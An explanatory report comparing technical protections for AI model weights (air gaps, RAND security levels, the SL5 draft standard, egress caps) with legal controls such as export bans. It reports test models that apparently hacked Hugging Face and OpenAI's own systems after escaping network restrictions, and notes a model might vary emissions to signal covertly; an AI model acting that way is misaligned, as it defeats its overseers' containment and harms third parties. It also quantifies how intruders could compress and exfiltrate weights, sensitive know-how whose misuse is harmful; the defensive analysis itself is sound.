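# Technical security for AI infrastructure compared with legal controls

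## What is protected, from whom, and what counts as an alternative to law

Technical security for AI infrastructure covers the ways a company can protect the machines, networks and buildings where it trains and runs AI models. A technical measure is a change to any of these that makes a harmful act impossible, slower or easier to notice. Governments pursue some of the same aims with legal controls, which are rules that the state backs with licences, duties, inspection, penalties or orders. People disagree about whether technical measures could replace legal ones, partly because "alternative to law" can mean at least three things.

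Suppose a government wants a powerful AI model to stay in the country. It can ban the export of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and prosecute anyone who sends them abroad. Alternatively, the company that holds the weights can keep them on a network with no outside connection, so that they cannot be transmitted from it. Both measures aim at the same result, but they bind different people, act at different times and fail in different ways.

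### Weights, and why a copy is enough

A language model learns by predicting text. During training, software gives it a passage, compares its prediction of what comes next with the real continuation, and slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the next prediction closer. The values left after an enormous number of repetitions are the weights, which hold nearly everything the model has learned. The architecture, which specifies how the numbers combine, takes far less space to write down.

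Training needs a data centre because the work is far too large for one machine. Thousands of accelerators (chips, such as GPUs, built for these calculations) split the work and exchange results over a fast internal network, often for months. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites an estimate of thousands of GPU-years for training OpenAI's GPT-4. It also cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

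Serving the finished model is less demanding. The data centre loads a copy of the weights into the memory of some accelerators. When a user's question arrives over the internet, these chips generate an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and send it to the user, who never receives the weights. RAND estimated the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

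That gap in cost makes a copy valuable. A thief who has the weights can skip the data, the research and the training run. He still needs accelerators to run the model on, and he needs the architecture, which RAND considers harder to keep secret than the weights and which he might work out from the weight file anyway. He also escapes supervision, because the company that trained the model can refuse requests and close accounts only on its own service.

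The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, while a thousand words of output take up a few kilobytes, so a stolen model should stand out against ordinary traffic. Commercial use, however, makes weights harder to protect. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a company has to protect them: training, research, internal use, a public service, and installation at another organisation that runs the model itself. An isolated network suits some of these settings, but it hardly suits a public service, which has to be connected to its customers. An export ban can apply in all five without any change to the network.

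None of this applies to open-weight models. Anyone can download their weights, so a company cannot keep them secret by guarding its own copy.

### Theft, misuse and loss of control

Most of the technical literature is concerned with the theft of model weights. Security engineers call this exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of a protected system. According to RAND, at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their day had leaked irreversibly by 2024. RAND's count relies on press reports about a Meta model that appeared online in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. The irreversibility matters because a court can punish a leaker but cannot recall every copy.

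Misuse means using a model, or the computing power around it, for a harmful or forbidden purpose without taking the weights. A customer might ask a model for help breaking into a bank, or rent accelerators to train something dangerous. A recent case involves distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. American security agencies warned in September 2026 that six AI firms based in China had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). This counts as misuse because distillation uses a model's answers to questions and doesn't take the weight file, though it is close to theft and RAND includes it in its list of attack methods.

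Loss of control means that the model itself acts against the people operating it. In the summer of 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, with no human directing the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive called the episode "very weird and unprecedented" (CBS News, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, 2026). *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks through software tools, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to the same article.

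The isolated network protects well against remote theft. It helps against distillation only if the company stops serving the public, and against a hostile model only if the model runs inside it and finds no way out. The export ban deters thieves whom a court can reach, but does little about domestic misuse. A hostile model is the hardest case for the ban, because fines and prison terms don't obviously deter a model. A statute therefore has to work through the people who build and run the model.

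### RAND's attackers and security levels

Whether a model is secure depends on who is trying to attack it. Much of the later discussion uses vocabulary from RAND's 2024 framework. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of the leading AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the model's weights. They included a method if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

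The 38 vectors fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing passwords and other credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- going around that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, such as distillation
- unusual routes to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical intrusion
- tampering with suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

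Some of these attacks are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The attackers who breached the password manager LastPass started from a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years. Armed break-ins and military takeover are at the far end of the list.

Each category can provide a separate way to reach the same file, so heavy spending on one does not make up for neglect of another. A company with excellent software can still lose its weights to an engineer who took a bribe. The isolated network blocks many remote attacks, but it does not stop the engineer, a burglar or a tampered chip. RAND also lists digital access to air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, as a separate attack vector.

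RAND sorts attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), by the resources behind an operation. Each security level is the protection a system needs against the class with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up RAND study, reprints the class definitions.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | What the attacker starts with | Level meant to resist it |
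|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider with far less | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure; or, for the insider, legitimate access | SL3 |
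| OC4, standard operation by a leading cyber institution | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operation by a top state | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

The most capable states can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. Eight of the attack vectors are probably beyond the reach of any attacker below OC4, so a company can be well defended against criminals and still be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service.

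SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, although RAND warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. To reach SL3, a company reduces the number of people who can access the weights directly and has everyone else use the model through software that makes it hard to copy. The company also requires more than one person to approve sensitive operations, and maintains two independent layers of security in case one fails.

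*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had taken weights, source code or customer data. If the charge is true, he was trying to record conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the research ideas behind a model can leak through a chat or a glimpse of a screen, which no cap on data transfer would prevent. A rival with enough computing power could use such ideas to train a strong model of its own without needing the weights.

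At SL4 the defender stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the critical points. Dedicated hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored, and confidential computing keeps the weights unreadable to the machine's operator, even during processing. RAND asks for four independent layers because it assumes that a state has a stock of software flaws nobody else knows about.

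SL5 requires eight layers and a completely isolated network, which is the network in the running example. RAND exempts weights in production use, because nobody had yet worked out how to serve customers under SL5 conditions. In 2024 it judged that no company could reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, written later by Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, says that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced AI and defend it against the top states. A draft standard for SL5 now exists, and the next section discusses it.

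The levels rest on expert judgement, which is less reliable at the higher levels. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some called limits on outgoing data extremely useful, while others called them ineffective and ruinous to normal work. "SL4" is therefore best read as an informed estimate of the protection required, because nobody has measured how often state operations fail against such a system.

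### A rule that punishes and a design that prevents

In *Code*, Lessig (2006) identifies four constraints on what people do: law, social norms, the market and architecture. Architecture is the way the world around us is built, which on a computer network includes the software and hardware. He gives the example of car radio theft. A state could raise the penalty to life in prison, so that stealing a radio is not worth the risk, or manufacturers could lock each radio electronically to one car, so that it stops working when removed. Either might stop the thefts, but the lock is cheaper and much less cruel.

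Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, finds several differences between law and architecture. Law punishes a person after he acts, whereas architecture constrains him as he acts: "one doesn't walk through a brick wall only to be punished later on". A law also has no effect without police, prosecutors and courts, while a lock, once in place, works without anyone enforcing it. And a law deters only people who know about it, but a lock stops even a burglar who has never thought about it.

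In *Regulation by Software*, Grimmelmann (2005) starts from Lessig's insight that code regulates, but argues that software belongs in its own category, separate from physical structures such as walls and roads. Two of his reasons are relevant to data centres. Software makes decisions mechanically, without further human judgement, and it prevents a forbidden act, whereas a law imposes a sanction afterwards.

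On this account, the isolated network has a real advantage over the export ban. The ban is most useful after the weights have been taken, once someone has noticed the loss, traced it, and found a culprit within reach of a court. A foreign intelligence officer will probably never appear in one. The network restricts him in the same way as a careless employee, and it does so before the weights are lost, which matters a lot when the harm cannot be undone.

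This contrast is easy to exaggerate, however. Law also acts before a violation, through licences and inspections, and Lessig says that his picture of law as a threat covers only one part of it. Most people also feel constrained by a law before they break it. Architectural constraints, meanwhile, are rarely absolute. Lessig points out that a thief can pick a lock or break down a door, and RAND's 38 attack vectors are in effect a list of ways to get past such barriers. Owners can also remove their own security measures, and the owner of an AI data centre has commercial reasons to relax them.

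Lessig also sees a drawback in architecture that enforces rules automatically. The original design for launching American nuclear missiles relied on crews in the silos, any of whom might refuse the order. Wiring every missile to one button would make launches more reliable, but it would remove a check that some people would want to keep. Similarly, a network that blocks every transfer of weights also blocks legitimate ones, such as a government-approved transfer to an ally, until someone builds a way to allow exceptions and decides who can authorize them.

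### Substitute, complement, instrument

That distinction makes the ambiguity in "alternative to law" easier to see. The same isolated network can relate to the export ban in three ways, depending on who decides that the network should exist and what happens to a company that switches it off.

If the network is a **substitute** for the ban, the state could repeal the ban, or never pass it, and the weights would be just as safe. This is the strongest sense of "alternative" and the hardest to defend, since it requires companies to build and maintain the network unprompted. Nevo doubts that they will. A company bears only part of the harm from a compromised model. For example, if a foreign state plants a hidden flaw for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. A company also falls behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security and they do not. Neither point proves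 that a law is the only remedy, because subsidies or customers who insist on security might also work. But both suggest that we can't infer how widely companies will adopt a security technology from the fact that a good one exists.

When the network is a **complement** to the ban, each covers some of the other's gaps. The network stops remote intruders who will never face a court, while the ban applies to an executive who is willing to sell the weights to a foreign buyer and can order the network removed. Lessig notes that constraints can also compete. A company might cite its isolated network to argue for lighter inspection, in which case the technical measure would weaken the legal one.

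An isolated network is an **instrument** of law when the state orders companies above some threshold to keep weights on it. Lessig gives similar examples. A government that wants more people to wear seatbelts can require cars to have automatic belts, and one that wants buildings open to wheelchair users can change the building code. Some existing statutes already address AI security in this way, and a later section covers them. Nevo leaves open whether governments would require or encourage the SL5 measures, or companies would adopt them on their own.

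Ordering companies to build something achieves little by itself. A RAND study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries found four elements critical to making companies comply: capable institutions with leadership behind them, clear requirements, a means of checking, and enforcement. If a legislature copied the SL5 list into a statute, it would supply only the clear requirements.

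Regulating through architecture can also make governments less accountable, which worries Lessig more than efficiency does. People can read a ban, argue about it and vote out whoever passed it, but they may never learn that a government asked for a restriction built into equipment, because it can look like an ordinary feature of the equipment. Lessig doesn't object to speed bumps, because everyone can see what they are for. A state that acts through data centres and chips would need to be about as open about what it had ordered and why.

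## Segmented networks, air gaps and weight enclaves

A state that ordered companies to keep model weights on an isolated network would have to define "isolated", because engineers use the word for several arrangements, some far easier to breach than others.

On an undivided network, any machine can try to connect to any other. An intruder who takes over one office laptop can use it to find a file server, steal a password there, and continue until they reach something valuable. Network segmentation divides the network into zones and blocks traffic between them except at a few controlled points. A firewall at each point checks the addresses and service type of every packet against a list of permitted connections. On the strictest setting, it drops everything not on the list, so an office laptop might reach the mail server but not the machines that train models.

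### Logical separation, physical separation and the air gap

Separation is logical if network zones share cables, switches or servers, and software or encryption keeps their traffic apart. It is physical if each zone has its own equipment. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) builds on a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards institute, under which physical separation can range from separate racks in one room to separate sites. Physically separate zones may still be connected by a cable with a firewall on it. An air gap removes the cable too, so data moves between the zones only if someone carries it.

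| Arrangement | What keeps the zones apart | What it assumes about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Logical separation | Settings, software or encryption on shared equipment | He cannot take over the shared equipment, steal an administrator's password or find a flaw in the software |
| Physical separation with a controlled connection | Separate equipment and a guarded crossing point | He cannot defeat the device at the crossing point or get into the room |
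| Air gap | No connection at all | He cannot get a person or an object to carry data across, and no forgotten cable or stray radio signal does it for him |

A carefully managed firewall may well stop ordinary criminals. It is less likely to stop a leading intelligence service, because a firewall is itself a computer running software and has flaws that such a service could exploit.

OpenAI's recent changes show that a company can add substantial isolation without an air gap. After its models got past network restrictions during a test in July 2026, security experts told Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, that such restrictions may no longer be enough for the models with the strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI then redesigned its network controls. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*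 (2026), an attacker who compromises a single workload or supporting service should not gain access to the internet or to other internal networks as a result. This commitment is useful, but it does not cover an attacker who compromises two of these components.

In October OpenAI went further and announced offline environments for training and evaluating frontier models in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Campbell (2026) reported the change in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The models now practise on stored copies of web pages. OpenAI cannot yet completely disconnect the infrastructure around them, because staff need outside connections to run and monitor experiments (林, 2026, *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外*).

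### How attackers have crossed air gaps

Armies and industrial plants have relied on air gaps for decades, and attackers have sometimes crossed them. The best-documented case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010. Its makers built it to damage centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, whose control systems had no internet connection. The worm could spread on USB drives and probably entered the plant on equipment that somebody carried in. Once there, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged responsibility.

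Military networks have had the same problem. William Lynn, then the American deputy secretary of defence, disclosed in 2010 that malicious code from an infected flash drive had spread to classified military systems in 2008.

Both attacks exploited the need to bring files into an isolated network. Without them, the software would go out of date and staff would have no new data. Intelligence Community News reports that free software packages and the weights of open-weight models are among the files that now cross the air gap into classified networks. Agencies bring in the weights as files from public websites because they cannot call a model over the internet. A developer who typed a package's name had a chance to notice a fake, but AI coding assistants often choose the packages and may not be able to tell a genuine one from a recently published lookalike.

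Stuxnet is a better guide to sabotage than to theft, though. Its makers needed to get in a small program that could do damage without sending data back, whereas someone stealing weights has to get terabytes out. An air gap makes that very hard to do remotely, but much less hard for an employee, who can carry several terabytes on a pocket-sized drive. The air gap therefore depends on rules about who may enter the room and what they may carry.

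AI companies have no comparable record to learn from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The leaks that RAND counted are consistent with this finding, because in those cases people outside the company had already received copies legitimately. An air gap around the developer's own network would not have stopped those leaks. Since no known theft of weights has tested air gaps in AI, the case for them rests on what states have done to other targets and what they could do to AI companies.

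### The SL5 standard

The most detailed public plan for an air-gapped AI network comes from the Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025. Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, led it. The group had around 40 people that May, according to a talk by Thiergart (2025, *Security*). When it published its draft standard in March 2026, about 100 engineers and other specialists from AI companies, government and data centre operators were taking part in the technical work.

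The draft is version 0.1 and deliberately incomplete. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an addition to the NIST catalogue and concentrated on requirements that a company has to plan for years ahead. The web edition of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which the group updated on 4 June, lists 43 controls and is still version 0.1. Its network chapter, *Security Architecture Overview*, matches the March text.

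The draft assumes RAND's strongest category of attacker (OC5), a top-priority operation by a leading state. The main customer Thiergart and colleagues have in mind is an AI company close to automating its own research. They expect such a company to get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. A foreign state would have strong reasons to steal the model or to stop a rival from having it.

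Besides the weights, the document's list of critical assets includes research and software that would help an adversary build a similar model, input data that someone could poison, and output text that someone could use for distillation. The document also treats a hostile model as a kind of insider threat, although this version contains no measures specific to it.

The outer boundary surrounds the whole SL5 network, where the company develops, trains and internally uses its protected models. The network has no external connections. Every office and data centre on it must be in a "Red Zone", a space built to rules adapted from those for American intelligence facilities. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows, and nobody may bring in a wireless device.

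Red Zones also need radio shielding, because electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a spy can record and interpret even without a cable connection. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model could vary these emissions on purpose to communicate. They require the racks that process protected weights to have 100 decibels of shielding over a wide range of frequencies, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion.

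Inside this network are the weight enclaves, the only places where systems may read the weights of a protected model directly. Training a model and running it both require that access. So do fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for some purpose, and mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers study a model's internal numbers to find out how it works. The main rules are these:

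- Each enclave stays within one facility, and no network link may connect it directly to another enclave.
- An enclave runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, so that the machine can check that nobody has altered it since. Nobody may write and run code there interactively.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, a measure that the next section examines.
- A transfer too large for that limit, such as a full copy of the weights, has to travel on encrypted physical media.
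- Links between sites on the wider SL5 network pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers.

Two zones let the company apply its strictest rules to a small area. Researchers try out unfinished code all day, and requiring approval for every line would stop most of their work. They can run this code in the wider network, which is still cut off from the outside world, while the weights stay in the zone where only approved code can run.

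### One research task, zone by zone

Suppose a researcher in a San Francisco office wants to know whether a new collection of mathematics problems would improve her company's best model. The weights are in an enclave at a data centre in Texas. Under the draft, her project would go roughly like this:

1. The collection arrives from outside at a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems. Software screens it for poisoned examples and other hostile content. Anything suspicious goes into quarantine, where staff review all of it or a sample. What passes moves into the SL5 network.
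2. From her office, which is also a Red Zone, she asks the model to design an experiment. Her request travels over an encrypted link to Texas and enters the enclave through a controlled interface.
3. Accelerators in the enclave read the weights and generate a plan and some code. To save bandwidth, the system can delete the text in which the model worked through the problem and send out only the finished answer.
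4. The code runs outside the enclave, on a confined machine with few privileges in the wider network. It might train a small, less sensitive model on the new problems. The protected weights are not needed for this and stay where they are.
5. The results look good, so she wants to fine-tune the protected model itself. That has to happen in the enclave, which means that her code first goes through testing and signing.
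6. If a second data centre needs the improved model, staff take the new weights there on encrypted drives.

The main benefit of the inner boundary is that an attacker who took over her computer at step 2 could not open the weight file, though he could query the model and read her research code. The boundary does less to protect the company's research ideas, which RAND describes as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Most of that is outside the enclave, where only the outer boundary protects it.

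Step 1 has a weakness much like the one Stuxnet exploited. An attacker who cannot reach the network could still try to plant hostile content in the data that the company brings in. Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated adversaries, and that reliable detection will take research breakthroughs.

### Is a network across several cities still air-gapped?

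An air gap is the absence of any connection between a protected network and outside networks. The link between San Francisco and Texas does not fit this definition neatly, because its cable leaves the building and runs for well over a thousand miles.

Two sites joined by an encrypted link can arguably still count as air-gapped, because both belong to the same protected network and the link connects that network only to itself. A device at each end encrypts all outgoing data and rejects any incoming data that did not come from the device at the other end. Governments run classified networks across many sites in much this way, and people commonly call them air-gapped.

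The company cannot guard every tunnel and exchange building along the cable's route. An attacker who reaches the cable can cut it, or record the traffic in the hope of decrypting it later. The attacker can also send signals to the encryptor, which has to process them at least far enough to reject them. If the encryptor's software has a flaw at that point, the attacker can get in remotely, which an air gap should rule out. The NIST catalogue treats encrypted tunnels as controlled connections, listing them alongside gateways and firewalls as "managed interfaces".

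The answer depends partly on the cable. A line that the company owns from end to end, with nobody else's equipment on it, arguably passes the test. If the line runs through a telephone company's equipment, it fails, because the protected network then connects to an outside one and the separation on that stretch is only logical, provided by encryption.

The enclaves raise a similar difficulty, because Thiergart and colleagues call them "air-gapped subnetworks" even though code and requests enter them from the wider network and answers come back. An enclave has no connection to the outside world, but it has a narrow, heavily guarded one to the wider network. A statute that used "air-gapped" without defining it would leave companies a lot of room for interpretation.

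Using two encryptors from different suppliers is meant to reduce the risk on the long links. Data passes through both, so an attacker who knows a flaw in one still has to get past the other. If the attacker had a one-in-ten chance of knowing a usable flaw in each, and the two chances were independent, he would get through both one time in a hundred. Real products are not fully independent, since two suppliers may use the same chip or software, and a state that spends years on the problem can work on both. Using two encryptors also makes the link less reliable. A secure encryptor should block all traffic when it breaks down, so a fault in either one would cut the link. The draft leaves open how to provide backups.

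Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can adequately secure a long-distance connection against a leading state, even with several certified encryptors in a row. The question appears again in the *Open Questions* chapter of the June edition. It concerns connections between enclaves, which the draft forbids in the meantime. But the permitted links in the wider network face the same attacker, and they carry research code that Thiergart and colleagues count among the critical assets. If long-distance connections can't be adequately secured, the remote office is a weak point in the design even though the weights never travel over its link.

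### What isolation costs

Isolation hinders training across several sites most. Frontier training depends on networks that move data quickly between accelerators, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), but two enclaves in different cities could exchange large amounts of data only by courier.

A courier delivering 100 terabytes of drives once a day moves as much data as a line running at nine gigabits per second, but the sites have to wait a day between exchanges. If one adjustment to the weights takes ten seconds, each site makes 8,640 of them between deliveries, and by then the two copies of the model have diverged. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could train separately by reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for good results) and combine their adjustments daily from physical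 media. They accept that training over several sites may be infeasible under their rules, or may need methods very different from today's. A company whose largest runs need more power than one site can supply would have to choose between scale and this level of security.

The SL5 network contains no system that the public can reach, so a company that wants to sell access to a protected model has to put a copy somewhere else, under weaker protection, and a thief would target that copy. The standard can therefore protect a model fully only as long as the company keeps it for internal use. Companies can tolerate this restriction if, as the standard predicts, the most valuable models produce their value inside the company through automated research, but few will accept it for long if the money still comes from customers.

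Research would also slow down, especially some safety research. Interpretability researchers typically write a few lines of code, look at the result and try something else. Because they need the weights, they would have to work in an enclave, where each new piece of code must be tested and signed before it runs. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its frontier research from its security work in the summer of 2026, even though those measures were much milder and did not include an air gap.

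### A target of 2028 or 2029

These protections take a long time to put in place because they depend on buildings and hardware. The shielding and continuous walls of a Red Zone are part of its construction, so a company cannot easily convert an ordinary data centre into one. Chip makers need years to design new security features into accelerators, so it is too late to request them once the chips are on sale.

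The Task Force therefore wants companies to prepare before they are sure they need SL5. It aims for leading companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of choosing to do so (SL5 Task Force, 2026). A company would put up suitable buildings and order suitable hardware now, keep working more or less normally, and move its most sensitive models behind the air gap when the danger seemed great enough. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the companies' internal models, puts their present security at roughly SL3. Thiergart's team is now building prototypes of SL5 data centres in coordination with AI companies, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart*.

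Early preparation makes sense even for someone who doubts that the full standard will ever be necessary. *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post for heads of security at AI companies, argues that a late and hurried move would hurt productivity far more than an early one, because engineers would have to use whatever their employer could put together quickly. Nevo proposes going beyond voluntary preparation, with a national sprint to reach SL5.

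The dates are still uncomfortably tight. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive said in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors. If either forecast is right, an SL5 network that is ready in 2029 will arrive after the moment its designers intended it for. The six months also matter, because a spy could copy the weights while the company is still moving them. The company therefore has to decide well before an attack, on evidence that will probably be ambiguous, and accept slower research while its rivals carry on.

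Under the draft, the company makes that decision alone. It also certifies its own buildings, with approval from its chief security officer or site manager. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. They have not settled the maximum rate at which data may leave an enclave, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Until they do, two companies could both claim to follow the standard while isolating their weights to very different degrees.

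## Limits on how much data can leave

The SL5 draft leaves blank an important figure, the maximum rate at which data may leave a weight enclave. A cap on outgoing data is called an egress limit. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) that if only 10 GB can leave a data centre, an attacker can steal at most 10 GB through that connection, whatever the method.

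Unlike most security measures, an egress limit is designed for an intruder who has already got in and found the weights. He still has to send out a file of a terabyte or more, and the lower the limit, the longer the company has to notice him. The limit is also simple, so it is easier to trust than a firewall. Rinberg, the study's lead author, says in an accompanying post, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), that enforcing it should take fewer than 200 lines of code, or just a wire that can't carry more than the permitted rate.

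A company has to send its customers their answers, so it can't set an egress limit below the volume of its legitimate output. The limit therefore works well only if the weights are much larger than the output sent over the same connection.

### From a forum post to a working control

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt set out the idea in detail in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), although he expected security specialists already knew it. He argued that a company's best model probably produces about as many tokens as it has parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A company is also unlikely to run its best model on vastly more text than it used for training, because by then training a better model would be worthwhile. Most of the text a model processes is input, which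 doesn't have to leave the data centre.

In 2024, Greenblatt applied this to a hypothetical GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights. If the model wrote a short book for every person on earth, it would produce about 800 trillion tokens. If the company could compress the books to a tenth of a bit per token, they would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. A small experiment for the post got below one bit per token, but reaching a tenth of a bit seemed to require further work. At one bit per token, the books would be as large as the weights, leaving no margin.

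He estimated about a 25% chance that inexpensive upload limits could force attackers to get past a data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance that the limits would be worth having even without such a strong guarantee. He later became somewhat less optimistic because companies had begun to favour smaller models. However, newer models do much of their work in long passages of reasoning that the user doesn't need to receive.

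RAND's 2024 report made an egress limit part of SL4, and Anthropic introduced a version in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 new security controls. They restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic describes these limits as more experimental than most of the other controls it highlights, which it considers established good practice.

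Anthropic expected its limits to become low enough, over time, that an intruder would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being caught. They were not yet that low in 2025, but setting them had already made the company better at spotting intruders, because it had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. It also saw the limits as preparation for air-gapped networks, in case it ever needed them.

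The 2025 report gives no figure for the cap, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. Anthropic has stayed interested in the subject since then. Its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on the security of model weights, and Rinberg's post from the same year says the company has rolled out egress limiting. Anthropic employees also helped write two of the three studies discussed below.

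### How long a theft would take

A short formula shows what a cap achieves:

T = S / (c × u × B)

T is the time an intruder needs to copy the weights, S is the size of the weights, and B is the cap on outgoing traffic. The compression factor, c, is how many times smaller the intruder can make the weights before sending them, and u is the share of outgoing traffic the intruder can use without being noticed. The company sets B and can lower u by monitoring its traffic, but it has little influence over c.

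Suppose the weights take up 1 TB, the cap is 100 MB per second, and an intruder can use 1% of the traffic. At 1 MB per second, he needs about 11.6 days to send the weights. If he can make the file 16 times smaller, he needs about 17 hours. A security team that takes a week to find him would be in time to stop the full-size transfer but too late to stop the smaller one.

The defender can also choose how long a theft should take and solve for B. Two years is a reasonable target, since newer models would probably have made the stolen one much less valuable by then. At c = 16 and u = 1%, the cap has to be about 0.1 MB per second (8.6 GB per day), a thousandth of the original figure.

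The two-year estimate, however, depends heavily on u, which is a guess about how well the company watches its network. If the intruder stops hiding and takes over the whole line (u = 1), the same cap delays him by only about a week. At 100 MB per second, he would finish in about ten minutes. The cap by itself guarantees only the delay at u = 1, and any longer delay depends on monitoring.

One reader of Rinberg's post objected that someone would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. Rinberg agreed, but he sees the cap as a backstop that limits the loss while people work out what is happening, however badly the other defences fail.

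Whether a company could operate under a limit of 0.1 MB per second depends on what it uses the model for. In his post, Rinberg estimates that about 20 of his colleagues in AI safety, who use coding agents as well as ordinary requests, receive about 5 GB a week from models. He guesses that OpenAI's entire service produces 1 TB of text a day, scaling up from the published traffic of OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many models.

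| Source of the output | Volume per day | Average rate | Compared with a cap of 0.1 MB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research group of about 20 | 0.7 GB | 0.008 MB per second | About a twelfth of the cap |
| Public service, Rinberg's estimate | 1 TB | 11.6 MB per second | About 116 times the cap |

The research group's output is well within the cap, and the output of about 240 people working at the same rate would also fit. A company with several thousand researchers would have to send out less data per person. The public service would far exceed the cap, so the strictest caps, like the SL5 network itself, suit only models that a company keeps for internal use.

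The cap can rise in proportion to the size of the weights, so a 5 TB model could have a cap of 0.5 MB per second for the same two years. Another reader of the post estimated that a single data centre sends out 1 to 10 TB of text a day, and that a leading model's weights are also 1 to 10 TB. If so, the ratio is no better than in the example. A company can also divide its service among several sites, each with its own cap, but an intruder with access to all of them can take a different piece of the weights from each.

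A cap set at average demand would slow the service at busy times, so a company needs to set it higher, and an intruder can use the spare capacity when demand is low. Rinberg suggests a limiter that allows short bursts but enforces a hard daily total.

### How small a thief could make the weights

The first of the three studies, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), concerns c, the compression factor. Companies often compress models two- to fourfold to run them more cheaply, and they need the compressed version to work quickly and well. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training, so he may be able to compress the file far more than its owner would.

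The researchers tested this on small open-weight models using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing scores about 25%. They compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the usual 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then repaired it by training it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of what its makers had used. Its score fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. When they applied the same training to random numbers instead of the compressed weights, the result scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

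A model with 7 billion parameters did much worse, with its score falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits per parameter. It had received only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain part of the loss.

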